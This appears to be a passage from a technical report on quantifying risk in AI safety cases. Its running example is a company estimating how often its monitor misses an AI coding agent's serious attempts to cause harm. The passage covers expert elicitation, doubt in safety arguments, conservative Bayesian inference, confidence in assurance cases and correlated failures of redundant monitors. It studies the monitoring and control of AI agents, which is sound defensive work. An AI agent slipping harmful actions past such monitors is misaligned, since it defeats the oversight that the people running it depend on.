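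The weights in any single study can also be unstable. In one study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with different sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0% to 100% of the total. They conclude that their results validate the method but not any specific combination of experts. Bolger and Rowe think ten seeds are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated (*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, 2020). They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

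Most experts do badly on the seed questions. Of the 516 experts in the 49 studies, only 133, or about a quarter, had a calibration score above the conventional cut-off of 5%. A company that asks one expert for a range and puts it straight into its safety case should therefore expect the range to be too narrow or in the wrong place.

### How to combine the answers

Suppose the company asks three experts for the monitor's miss rate in serious attempts, and they answer 0.1%, 1% and 20%. If the chance of an attempt stays at 5% and the chance of grave harm after a miss stays at 10%, the yearly risk depends heavily on how the company combines the three answers.

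| Rule | Combined miss rate | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 1.3% | 1 in 16,000 |
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0% | 1 in 2,800 |
| Highest answer | 20% | 1 in 1,000 |

All three results meet the company's target of 1 in 1,000, though the last only equals it. If the target were 1 in 10,000, the same expert estimates would meet it when combined by geometric mean but not by arithmetic mean.

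The arithmetic mean is appropriate if the company thinks that one of the experts is right but has no idea which. The three answers imply risks of 1 in 200,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 1,000, which average 1 in 2,800. The highest answer accounts for 95% of that average, so one overly pessimistic expert can make the safety case fail. If the most optimistic expert had said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the mean answer would still be 7.0%, but if the most pessimistic had said 60%, it would be 20.4%, just above the 20% at which the company misses its original target.

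The geometric mean is appropriate if all three experts are estimating the same rate and each is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by that factor, because their errors then tend to cancel out. But an overconfident optimist has as much influence on the result as an alarmist. Changing the lowest answer from 0.1% to 0.0001% cuts the geometric mean tenfold, to 0.13%. The result also depends on how the company words the question. If the experts give the same opinions as catch rates (99.9%, 99% and 80%), the geometric mean is 92.5%, which implies a miss rate of 7.5% instead of 1.3%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.3% either way.

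The arithmetic mean is usually the better choice for a safety case, because a company that can't say why the pessimist is wrong has no grounds for giving that view so little influence. Before using either mean, though, the company should find out why the answers differ by a factor of 200. The expert who said 20% may have included actions that the monitor never reads, or may know of a kind of attempt that the others had not considered.

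Ranges raise the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Suppose each expert is 90% confident that the true rate is between half and double their best guess. The company could average the three lower ends and the three upper ends, which gives a range of 3.5% to 14%. This is below the 20% limit but excludes every expert's best guess. The company could instead average the three probability distributions with equal weight. If they are log-normal, the 90% range is then about 0.06% to 31%, which shows how much the experts disagree and extends well above the limit.

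In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the first approach, averaging percentiles, produced combined forecasts so poorly calibrated that a standard test would reject 18 of them at the 5% level and nine at the 0.1% level. Colson and Cooke note that practitioners often use this method without realising that it differs from averaging distributions.

### Risk models for AI misuse

The most detailed attempt to apply elicitation to AI risk comes from the non-profit SaferAI and its collaborators. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide the work into six steps. They choose scenarios, break each into parts, estimate the risk without AI, pick test results that indicate what an AI model can do, ask experts how those abilities would change each part, and combine the answers by simulation.

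The companion study of cyberattacks covers nine scenarios, from simple phishing to state espionage. In each, the expected yearly damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The chance that an attempt succeeds is itself a product, because the attacker has to succeed at each of several stages. Murray and colleagues took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and asked for the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before.

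They estimated the risk without AI from past incidents and had an expert review each scenario. To test one reviewer, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities he was to check, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but three planted errors are a small sample. The formula for a test with no misses gives a 95% upper bound of 63% on the share of such errors he would overlook.

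To turn test results into probabilities, Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks in two cybersecurity benchmarks by difficulty and picked five from each. For each task, they asked experts to imagine an AI model that could reliably solve that task and all easier ones, but usually failed at harder ones. The experts then estimated, for example, the chance that a criminal group using that model would get through a given stage of an attack. For one scenario with ten factors, each expert made 50 estimates, gave a range and reasons for each, and then did a second round. Anyone can then use these answers to look up the risk for a new model from its benchmark score, but the result is only accurate if the experts correctly judged what the score implies for real attacks.

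A company could use the same approach for its monitor by asking experts what share of serious attempts it would miss if it had missed none, three or 30 of 300 planted cases. The answers would still be judgements, but they would show how far each expert thinks the test results carry over to real attempts. An expert who gives nearly the same answer for all three results does not think the test is informative.

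Murray and colleagues combined the answers by repeatedly picking an expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. This averages the experts' distributions with equal weights and keeps each expert's answers together, which matters when someone is pessimistic about everything. Suppose one expert gives 2%, 0.5% and 5% for the three inputs in the coding-agent example, and another gives 20%, 20% and 50%. Averaging each input before multiplying gives a risk of about 1 in 320, while averaging the two experts' final risks gives about 1 in 100.

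The nine experts considered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. The mean of the combined risk distribution was above its 75th percentile, so a minority of very high estimates determined the expected damage. Some answers also suggested that the experts were tired or had overlooked information. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, and another gave identical answers for all the tasks linked to a factor.

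Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they knew their view was unusual. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. It measures how experts treat disagreement, not whether they are right. The study had no seed questions of the kind Cooke uses, so it could not show which experts were well calibrated.

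For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to give estimates as five different cybersecurity experts. In the ransomware scenario, which had both human and model estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and its overall estimate of how much AI increases the risk was lower too, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did, possibly because giving one model five descriptions does not produce five independent opinions.

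These differences can affect the conclusions. In two of the nine scenarios, the calculated risk fell when attackers used the AI of the time. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's prediction that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those for attacks without AI. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers its mean, even if the most likely value stays the same.

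Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found it promising that simulated experts' estimates can correlate strongly with those of human experts. But a simulated expert may agree with people only because it learned from what they wrote, in which case it would repeat their mistakes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their own exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing numbers is still worthwhile because it lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

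### Whether experts can estimate a miss rate

Questions about past food prices are a fair test of someone who will forecast food prices. For a monitor's miss rate in serious attempts, the obvious seed questions are a weaker test, because they are about its miss rates on sets of planted cases that the experts have not seen. Predicting these well shows that an expert knows a lot about the monitor and about planted cases. It doesn't show that the expert can use results on planted cases to estimate the miss rate in serious attempts, which is what the company asked the experts to do.

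Experts' errors on seeds about a single monitor also tend to be correlated. If the monitor has a flaw that nobody expected, the truth will be above most experts' best guesses on every seed, and a well-calibrated expert will score very badly because of one surprise. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found in simulations that the usual calculation can reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should reject 5%. In three real studies, his main estimates implied that 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them carries no more information than about 15 independent seeds. The company would therefore learn more from seeds about several different monitors than from many seeds about its own.

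Adding experts does not remove an error they share. If nine experts are each typically wrong by a factor of five, for unrelated reasons, the geometric mean of their answers will typically be wrong by a factor of only about 1.7. If all nine are too low by a factor of five because they have read the same published tests and never seen a serious attempt, the mean is also too low by a factor of five. Their close agreement would then make the company more confident in a wrong number. Seed questions can reveal a shared error only if it also affects the experts' answers to them.

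Forecasts of AI progress suggest that experts share errors. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants estimated the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave it a chance of about 2%, and specialists about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This result alone is weak evidence of shared error, since events with a probability of 9% sometimes happen, but both groups also underestimated progress on benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge.

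Underestimating progress is dangerous in a safety case that argues a model is unable to cause harm, because the developer will keep relying on that argument after the model becomes able to. The effect on a miss rate is less clear, since a more capable agent may be harder to catch, but a more capable model may also make a better monitor. The developer can reduce the risk of this error by asking experts only about the agent and monitor it is running now, and asking them again when it replaces either one.

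## What doubt about the argument does to the number

A company's figure for its monitor's miss rate may be wrong, whether it comes from a test, a plausibility argument or a panel of experts. The safety case therefore depends on both the claimed miss rate and the probability that the claim is false. The company with the coding agent claims that its monitor misses at most 1% of serious attempts, but it may also think there is a 10% chance that this claim is false. That 10% is its doubt, which describes the company's knowledge rather than the monitor, and the remaining 90% is its confidence. Doubt can affect the calculated risk far more than the claimed miss rate does.

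### The worst case for a doubtful claim

To calculate the yearly risk, the company needs the probability that the monitor will miss the next serious attempt. If the company is unsure of the miss rate, that probability is the average of the rates it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The average depends on how high the rate would be if the claim were false, and the company may have no idea what that rate would be.

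Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out the worst case. Suppose an expert will say only that a failure probability is at most y, with doubt x. The average is then highest if the failure probability is exactly y when the claim is true and 1 when it is false:

expected failure probability ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

For the monitor, this gives 0.10 + 0.01 − 0.001, or 10.9%. Using 10.9% instead of 1% raises the yearly risk about elevenfold, from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 1,800. Nearly all of the 10.9% comes from the doubt. Claiming a miss rate of 0.1% with the same doubt would lower the limit only to 10.1%, while halving the doubt about the original claim would lower it to 6%.

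The formula requires very high confidence when the required probability is small. Engineers who need a failure probability of 0.001 sometimes collect evidence for a stronger claim, such as 0.0001, and then treat the weaker one as certain. For the worst-case average to stay at 0.001, their doubt about the stronger claim can be at most 0.0009, so they need 99.91% confidence in it. A requirement of 0.00001 would take more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues think experts are unlikely to express such confidence and that nobody would believe them if they did.

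The company's own target, a risk of at most 1 in 1,000 a year, is much easier to meet. The break-even miss rate for that target was 20%, so the company can have up to 19% doubt about the 1% claim and still meet it. If the target were 1 in 10,000, the break-even rate would be 2%, and the company could have only about 1% doubt.

Doubt raises the average even without the worst-case assumption, because the true failure rate can be much further above a small estimate than below it. The range used earlier for the miss rate, with a median of 1% and a 95th percentile of 8%, has a mean of 2.2%. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge the failure probability of a safety system. Three doubters gave very high values. The others were about 90% confident that the probability was below 0.01, yet their answers implied an average of about 0.01.

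### Flawed calculations of very small risks

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a related argument about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk, such as the risk from experiments in particle physics. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

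where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The second term is then one in a million, so the overall probability is about 1,000 times higher than the report's figure. The same assumptions would raise a claim of 10⁻⁷ a year, the objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

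Ord and colleagues support the one in 1,000 with evidence about how often experts make mistakes. They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though a mistake can kill. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Many such errors are harmless, so these figures do not measure how often a safety argument reaches the wrong conclusion. But they make it hard to believe that an argument has less than a one in a billion chance of containing a serious flaw.

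The correction matters most when the claimed probability is tiny. If the argument for the monitor's 1% miss rate had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the worst-case average would rise only to 1.1%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic risks. For a figure that small, almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong.

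Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw in an argument could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but they point out that almost any alternative to an extremely low probability is higher. A second, independent argument reduces the doubt, which is their answer to the objection that no argument could ever be good enough because every argument might be flawed. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million, provided that they share no assumption or source of error.

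### How bad a wrong argument would be

In the example by Ord and colleagues, the catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed. The formula x + y − xy assumes that failure is certain if the argument is flawed, which would raise their estimate from one in a million to about one in 1,000. That seems too pessimistic, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and a monitor that misses more than 1% of serious attempts may still catch most of them.

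Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that certain failure is a worst case. An expert might instead be sure that the claim is wrong by no more than a factor of 100, though Bloomfield and colleagues consider this assumption harder to defend. Under it, supporting 0.001 would take 91% confidence in 0.0001 instead of 99.91%. The assumption does not help with a claimed miss rate of 1%, since 100 times 1% is 100%. The company would have to defend a limit below 100%, and the result depends heavily on that limit. The doubt in the table stays at 10%.

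| Miss rate if the claim is wrong | Expected miss rate | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 20% | 2.9% | 1 in 6,900 |
| 50% | 5.9% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 100% | 10.9% | 1 in 1,800 |

To choose among these rows, the company can list the ways in which its claim of a 1% miss rate might be wrong. Suppose it thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent's actions do not reach the monitor at all, and an 8% chance that the planted cases were too easy. If they were too easy, suppose it can still defend a limit of 20% on the miss rate. The expected miss rate is then 0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 100% + 0.08 × 20%, or 4.5%. Safeguards stayed off for eleven months on some of Anthropic's platforms, which suggests that the first fault could realistically cause a total failure. The company should also reserve some doubt for faults it has not thought of. It has no basis for a limit below 100% for those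 faults, so the harsh assumption is hard to avoid for them.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Evidence of successful operation reduces the doubt. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how much it helps, partly because of a dispute over Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. The reactor's software-based protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands (occasions when it had to act), but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because there was a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted that figure. At one stage, people seemed to reason that reasonable confidence in 1 in 10,000 allowed them to treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Without further evidence, that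 would require the 99.91% confidence calculated above.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior, but in conservative Bayesian inference the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the monitor's miss rate is at most 1%. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the worst result after updating on the evidence. An assessor who holds the stated belief therefore cannot be too optimistic about the rest of the prior.

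Before any test, the worst prior puts the 10% doubt on a miss rate of 100%, which gives 10.9% again. After one representative case that the monitor catches, a rate of 100% is impossible. After 50 such cases, very high rates are so improbable that they hardly affect the average, while rates just above 1% barely raise it. The most damaging place for the 10% doubt is now a miss rate of about 3%. A monitor with that rate has a 22% chance of catching all 50 cases, compared with 61% for one that misses 1%. By Bayes' rule, the doubt falls from 10% to 3.9%, and the expected miss rate is

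0.961 × 1% + 0.039 × 3% = 1.08%.

The yearly risk is then about 1 in 18,600, almost back to the original 1 in 20,000. The table compares this example with one that Bishop and colleagues calculated for a much stronger claim.

| Cases or demands without a failure | Monitor: 90% confident in at most 1% | Bishop and colleagues: 99% confident in at most 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.30% |
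| 10 | 1.4% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 1.08% | 0.057% |
| 100 | 1.04% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 0.050% |

These gains depend on the test cases being representative and on someone knowing for certain whether each one was a failure. If the company's 10% doubt is about whether planted cases resemble serious attempts, catching 50 planted cases does not reduce it. The method therefore works best on doubts about problems the test would have exposed, such as the monitor not working at all.

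The result also never falls below the rate the assessor first claimed, however many successes follow, because the worst prior assumes the rate is no better than claimed. Bishop and colleagues show that an assessor can get past this limit by also stating a probability that the system has no faults. In their example, a 50% probability of no faults lowers the result after 1,000 successful demands from 0.050% to 0.019%. Such a belief can be reasonable for simple software with a mathematically verified design. It seems hard to defend for a monitor that has to interpret an AI agent's actions, since having no faults would mean never missing anything.

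Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. Suppose the company wants to know the chance that its untested monitor will miss both of two serious attempts. The worst case is just over 10%, because if the claim is wrong and the monitor misses everything, it will miss both attempts. Squaring the 10.9% for one attempt would wrongly give 1.2%. The company has to find the worst prior again for each new claim.

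Salako and Muhammad also give a general solution that allows the assessor to state probabilities for several ranges of failure rate and the tests to include some failures. As the assessor adds more ranges, the result approaches an ordinary Bayesian one. They note that even small departures from independence between test results can have a significant effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the method to tests whose results may depend on one another, which matters for a company whose planted cases are rewordings of a few ideas.

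Conservative Bayesian inference also helps explain how regulators can certify airliners without the impossible amounts of testing described earlier. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that if engineers start with 95% confidence that an aircraft system has no critical faults, and then see n hours without a failure, they can expect about another 10n failure-free hours. The first few aircraft need assurance only for their first few months, and their flying hours then support the next period. About 10,000 hours of testing might therefore be adequate. The approach relies on strong confidence before the first flight and on later aircraft using the same system. A company that replaces its agent or monitor every few months would have to keep arguing that the old record still applies.

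### Confidence in a whole argument

A reviewer may doubt each of the many claims in a safety case. If the conclusion needs every claim to be true, there are two simple ways to calculate confidence in it. One is to multiply the confidence figures for the claims, which assumes that the doubts are independent. The other is to add up the doubts, which gives an upper limit on the doubt about the conclusion even if they are not independent.

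Bloomfield and Rushby used both rules in Assurance 2.0, their method for building and reviewing safety cases. Reviewers first check that each step follows logically from the claims and evidence below it. They then look for defeaters, reasons a claim or step might be wrong. Developers must answer each defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. Numbers come after these checks and do not replace them.

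*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the claim that an AI system lacks the ability to add unacceptable cyber risk. It calculates confidence for a fragment of the case with seven components. Whether a reviewer multiplies the confidence in each component or adds up the doubts, 95% confidence in the fragment requires 99.3% confidence in every component. With 95% confidence in each, the total would be only 70% by multiplication, or 65% by adding the doubts.

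Barrett, Fox and colleagues thought it would be very hard to reach 99.3% confidence, especially for judgements about future events, and harder still for a complete safety case. Like Murray and colleagues, they had language models stand in for experts to get figures for individual claims. This makes the figures easier to reproduce but not necessarily accurate. They still recommend assessing confidence, because doing so improves the safety case even when the final number is not credible.

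The rules give even less useful results for a full-sized case. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) list six published cases that average about 130 items each, counting both pieces of evidence and unresolved doubts. If a reviewer had 99% confidence in each of 130 items, multiplication would give 27% confidence in the conclusion, and adding the doubts would give zero. The rules also penalise detail. A reviewer with 99% confidence that the monitor receives all of the agent's actions might split this claim into ten, one for each type of action, and have 99% confidence in each. Multiplying them gives 90%, even though the argument is now more thorough.

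In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the results are always very low and hardly depend on the structure of the argument. Their new method uses different formulas depending on how the supporting claims are related. For example, testing and a mathematical analysis of the code may both support the claim that software is correct, so a reviewer should be more confident with both than with either alone. If each leaves 10% doubt, the chance that both are wrong is 1% when the doubts are independent, and up to 10% when the testing and the analysis could share a flaw.

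Some critics doubt that anyone should calculate confidence at all. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway published counterexamples in which several proposed methods gave implausible results. To illustrate the problem, suppose a method averages a reviewer's confidence that developers have dealt with each of 20 hazards. If the reviewer is 99% confident about 19 of them and 5% confident about the last, the average is 94%, although developers have almost certainly neglected one hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their new method avoids the published counterexamples. Even if it does, its figures may not match how often safety cases turn out to be right, and nobody has the records to check that for advanced AI.

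Bloomfield and Rushby also respond to the criticism that numbers give a false sense of precision. They point out that words can mislead too, and that officials who interpreted "fair chance" differently contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion. In their view, numbers are useful for comparing arguments and for finding the claims the conclusion depends on most. Numbers can still be useful for both purposes when they contain errors that would make the overall percentage worthless.

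Graydon and Holloway also found no empirical evidence that the methods were practical for large arguments. Diemert and Weber estimated how long three of them would take on a case with about 350 elements. With sensible default settings, the estimates were 13 hours for Certus (their own method), 14 hours for one based on Bayesian networks, and 26 hours for one based on Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability. In the worst case, Certus would require more than 10,000 decisions. The estimates assume that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes, and these judgements account for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. Five minutes may be enough to check that someone approved a document, but judging whether planted cases resemble serious attempts would take longer.

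A single percentage also does not show how much evidence supports it. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, address this with Subjective Logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three add up to 1, and uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates, so having no evidence looks different from having strong evidence on both sides. Herd and colleagues assign an opinion to each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and combine these opinions through the argument. They can also keep a conclusion conditional on an assumption, such as confidence in the miss rate "if the planted cases are representative". But for each step, someone still has to judge how believable the conclusion would be if the premise were true and if it were false.

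Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply the same logic to a program that detects traffic cones. The program found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106. From these counts, they calculate a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance, with an uncertainty of only 0.0008. This calculation treats a detection rate as a degree of belief. A reviewer who knows that the program detects about 96% of cones should be almost certain that it meets a requirement of 90% and almost certain that it fails one of 99%.

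They then add uncertainty to allow for limited knowledge of the test data's quality. How much to add is a judgement, and for a monitor tested on planted cases, it could matter more than the test result. Their method also updates confidence during use, raising it gradually while the detector performs well and cutting it at once when the detector misses too many cones. In their simulation, the true positions of the cones were known. A company has no such record of serious attempts, so its confidence would also rise after misses that nobody noticed.

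A number also doesn't show whether the decision-maker understands the argument behind it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) extends Assurance 2.0 to cover this understanding, using the example of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write code for its products. The decision-maker has to explain, challenge and revise the safety argument, and record what they do not understand and whether it matters. The researchers have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them.

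## Multiplying estimates across several safeguards

The company with the coding agent can also lower its risk by adding a second monitor. Suppose each monitor misses 1% of serious attempts, and an attempt goes unnoticed only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of serious attempts, and the yearly risk falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2 million. A third monitor of the same quality would lower it to 1 in 200 million.

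Safety cases multiply estimates in this way because very small probabilities are hard to test directly. The company needs about 300 planted cases without a miss to show that one monitor misses at most 1%, but about 30,000 to show that two monitors together miss at most 0.01%. Multiplying a separate 1% estimate for each monitor appears to avoid most of that testing.

The saving depends on independence, which here means that the second monitor misses 1% of the attempts that get past the first, just as it misses 1% of the rest. Its miss rate on the attempts that get past the first has to be estimated separately, and a test of 300 cases provides hardly any evidence for it. If the first monitor misses three of the 300 and the second catches all three, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 63%. To lower the bound to 1%, the company would need about 300 attempts that the first monitor misses, which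 takes about 30,000 planted cases, as many as the direct test requires.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, raised the same problem for fault-tolerant software. When failure rates are very low, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, and they considered the subjective arguments for independence too weak to treat it as an axiom.

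### The beta-factor model

Redundant equipment can fail together for one reason, for example when two pumps share a power supply. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they often allow for it with the beta-factor model. According to *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety Critical Railway Systems*, this is the most widely adopted approach in industries such as nuclear power and railways. The factor β is the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause. For two monitors that each miss a share p of attempts,

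joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 1% and β = 10%, this gives 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the rate under independence.

| β | Two monitors both miss | Three monitors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

Even a β of 1% doubles the joint miss rate of two monitors. At 10%, adding a third monitor barely lowers the joint miss rate, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* also covers models with more parameters, such as the multiple Greek letter model, which allow a shared cause to disable only some of the components.

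Estimating β takes a lot of judgement. Engineers who follow IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, use a checklist of 37 questions on design, operation and other matters. Experts chose the questions and the points for each answer, and a table converts the total into a β. Appendix 10 of *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, "Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model", has a similar scoring sheet. In one of its two columns, an engineer can award up to 85 points if the channels are on separate circuit boards, 90 if they are in separate racks and 95 if they are in separate rooms. The engineer decides what share of each maximum to award. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, covers several such methods, which may give different values of β for the same equipment.

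The nuclear industry can check these judgements against its records of common-cause failures. The company has no such records for its monitors. It could write its own checklist to record whether the monitors use the same underlying model, read the same logs or follow the same definition of harm, but it would have little basis for deciding whether the answers imply a β of 5% or 50%.

### Cases that are hard for every monitor

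Monitors can also fail together without sharing a defect, because some attempts are harder to catch than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences for computer programs, and their result carries over to monitors. Let θ(x) be the chance that a monitor, picked at random from all those the company might have built, misses attempt x. The average of θ over all attempts is the ordinary miss rate. Two monitors picked separately both miss attempt x with probability θ(x)², so over all attempts

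joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

A variance is never negative, so the joint miss rate is at least as high as it would be if the safeguards' misses were independent. The two rates are equal only if every attempt is equally hard to catch.

Suppose that 2% of attempts are hard, that each monitor has a 50% chance of missing a hard attempt, and that no monitor misses the others. Each monitor misses 1% of all attempts. Two monitors both miss 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their miss rates. Even if separate teams built the monitors without any contact, an attempt that the first monitor misses must be a hard one, so the second has a 50% chance of missing it too. The 0.5% is the sum of the squared mean of the miss probability across attempts (0.01%) and its variance (0.49%).

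A third monitor would halve the joint miss rate, to 0.25%, instead of dividing it by 100. If the company acted only when at least two of the three raised an alarm, it would do no better than with a single monitor, since the majority would also miss half of the hard attempts. Majority voting can even increase the miss rate. If 1.25% of attempts were hard and each monitor missed 80% of those, a single monitor would still miss 1% of all attempts, but a majority of three would miss 1.1%. The company should therefore investigate whenever any monitor raises an alarm, although two monitors that each flag 3% of harmless actions could then flag up to 6% between them.

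The same arithmetic applies to doubt about a test that both monitors passed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the planted cases were too easy and each monitor misses 20% of serious attempts. Otherwise, each misses 1%. Even if the monitors' misses are independent in both situations, the expected joint miss rate is 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.2², or 0.21%.

### Experiments with independently written programs

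Copies of a machine part tend to wear out at different times, so redundancy protects well against wear. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports on a later NASA experiment, points out that redundancy does not automatically protect against design faults in software. In the 1980s, some engineers nevertheless expected that if separate teams wrote versions of the same program, a majority vote among the versions would correct nearly all errors.

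Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To qualify, a program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

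The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two of those cases, eight programs failed together. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so they were not a product of one university's teaching. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited.

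Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students blamed the result on inexperienced programmers, a casual development process and too little testing. They also said their own experiments had produced different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that none of the UCLA experiments had tested for independence. The most recent one had counted identical faults, but programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. They also pointed out that a NASA team, which included one of the critics, had tested 20 programs from four universities and rejected independence too.

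Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, though their original claim was narrow. They had studied one small program and concluded only that its versions did not fail independently. According to their reply, a single version failed in 0.07% of cases on average and three versions voting together failed in 0.004%, an improvement of about 18 times. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the improvement would have been about 640 times.

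In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the screening. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, across languages and agent systems.

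Ron and colleagues also tried all 17,296 possible groups of three. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 groups never failed. But the other 5,452 groups failed about 416 times on average, and no group failed more than 419 times. Voting removed the rare failures of unusually bad programs, but almost none of the failures from the common mistake when two programs in a group had made it.

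### Shared errors between language models

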